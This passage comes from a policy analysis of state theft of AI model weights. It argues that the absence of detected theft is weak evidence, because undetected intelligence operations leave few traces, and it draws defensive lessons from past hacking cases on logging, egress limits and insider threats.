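An intelligence service would keep the model for its own staff, so suppose outsiders would have spotted a copy only 10% of the time. The same lack of sightings would then lower the chance of theft only to 28%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the official's argument works fairly well when the suspected thief is a company and hardly at all when it is a spy agency. An American security officer could have made the same argument about the atomic bomb until the Soviet test in August 1949, four years after Fuchs described the weapon to the Soviets.

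Similarity between a Chinese model and an American one is now poor evidence that someone stole weights, because Chinese models come much closer to American ones than they used to and distillation can make them answer alike.

Gladstone's technology chief, Edouard Harris, said that what American developers were building was "just being stolen on a routine basis", but gave the newspaper no evidence for it. We would expect to see no sign of theft whether a careful intelligence service had stolen a model or nobody had, so the lack of signs doesn't support either conclusion.

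The whole record of state hacking has the same problem, because it contains only cases that somebody discovered. Investigators find groups that attack many victims, reuse their tools, stay for years or make careless mistakes. APT1 did all of these. An intelligence service that copied one model and never came back would leave far fewer traces. RAND accordingly warns that an estimate based only on detected operations will be too low. That is true of how often states succeed, but it doesn't mean that most of their attempts succeed, because the undetected cases also include failures.

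If a developer keeps complete records of the data leaving the servers that hold its model's weights, stores those records where an intruder cannot alter them, and enforces a hard limit on outbound data, then the absence of a large transfer is real evidence that nobody copied the model over the network.

### Which defensive lessons still apply

The most useful lesson from past attacks is to plan for an intruder who is already inside. Google learned this in 2009. The lesson applies better to model weights than to source code, because thousands of engineers have to read code but very few people need to read weights. A developer can keep just a few copies of the weights behind hardware limits and assign its best staff to protect them.

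Keeping logs matters at least as much for AI developers as it did for earlier targets. Many of Brickstorm's victims had deleted the logs that would have shown how the intruders got in. A developer should keep its logs for several years, including those from network appliances and suppliers' accounts. Contractors need the same scrutiny as staff, since a contractor has already given outsiders a way to reach a restricted model.

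Restricting what each employee can see also remains sound, mainly for protecting training methods. It would have reduced the number of documents Ding could open, though he could still have copied the ones he needed for his job.

Other past patterns are much less reliable for model weights. Aircraft makers had some protection because their designs were hard to use, and RSA could replace its tokens. An AI developer has neither protection, so money spent before a theft does far more good than money spent afterwards. After a theft, the developer can do little except shut the thief out before the next model exists.

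Defenders also can't count on recognising an attacker's tools the way Lockheed did in 2009, because AI agents can now rewrite malware at almost no cost. They can't rely on outsiders to warn them either. Outsiders exposed many earlier thefts because the thieves had attacked several companies, published what they took, or tried to sell it. A state that stole one model for its own use would have no reason to do any of these things.

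Threats of punishment are also weaker. Prosecutors could not prove that Ding meant to help the Chinese state, even though they had his files and business plans. A government that wanted to punish the secret use of a stolen model would first have to learn of the theft.
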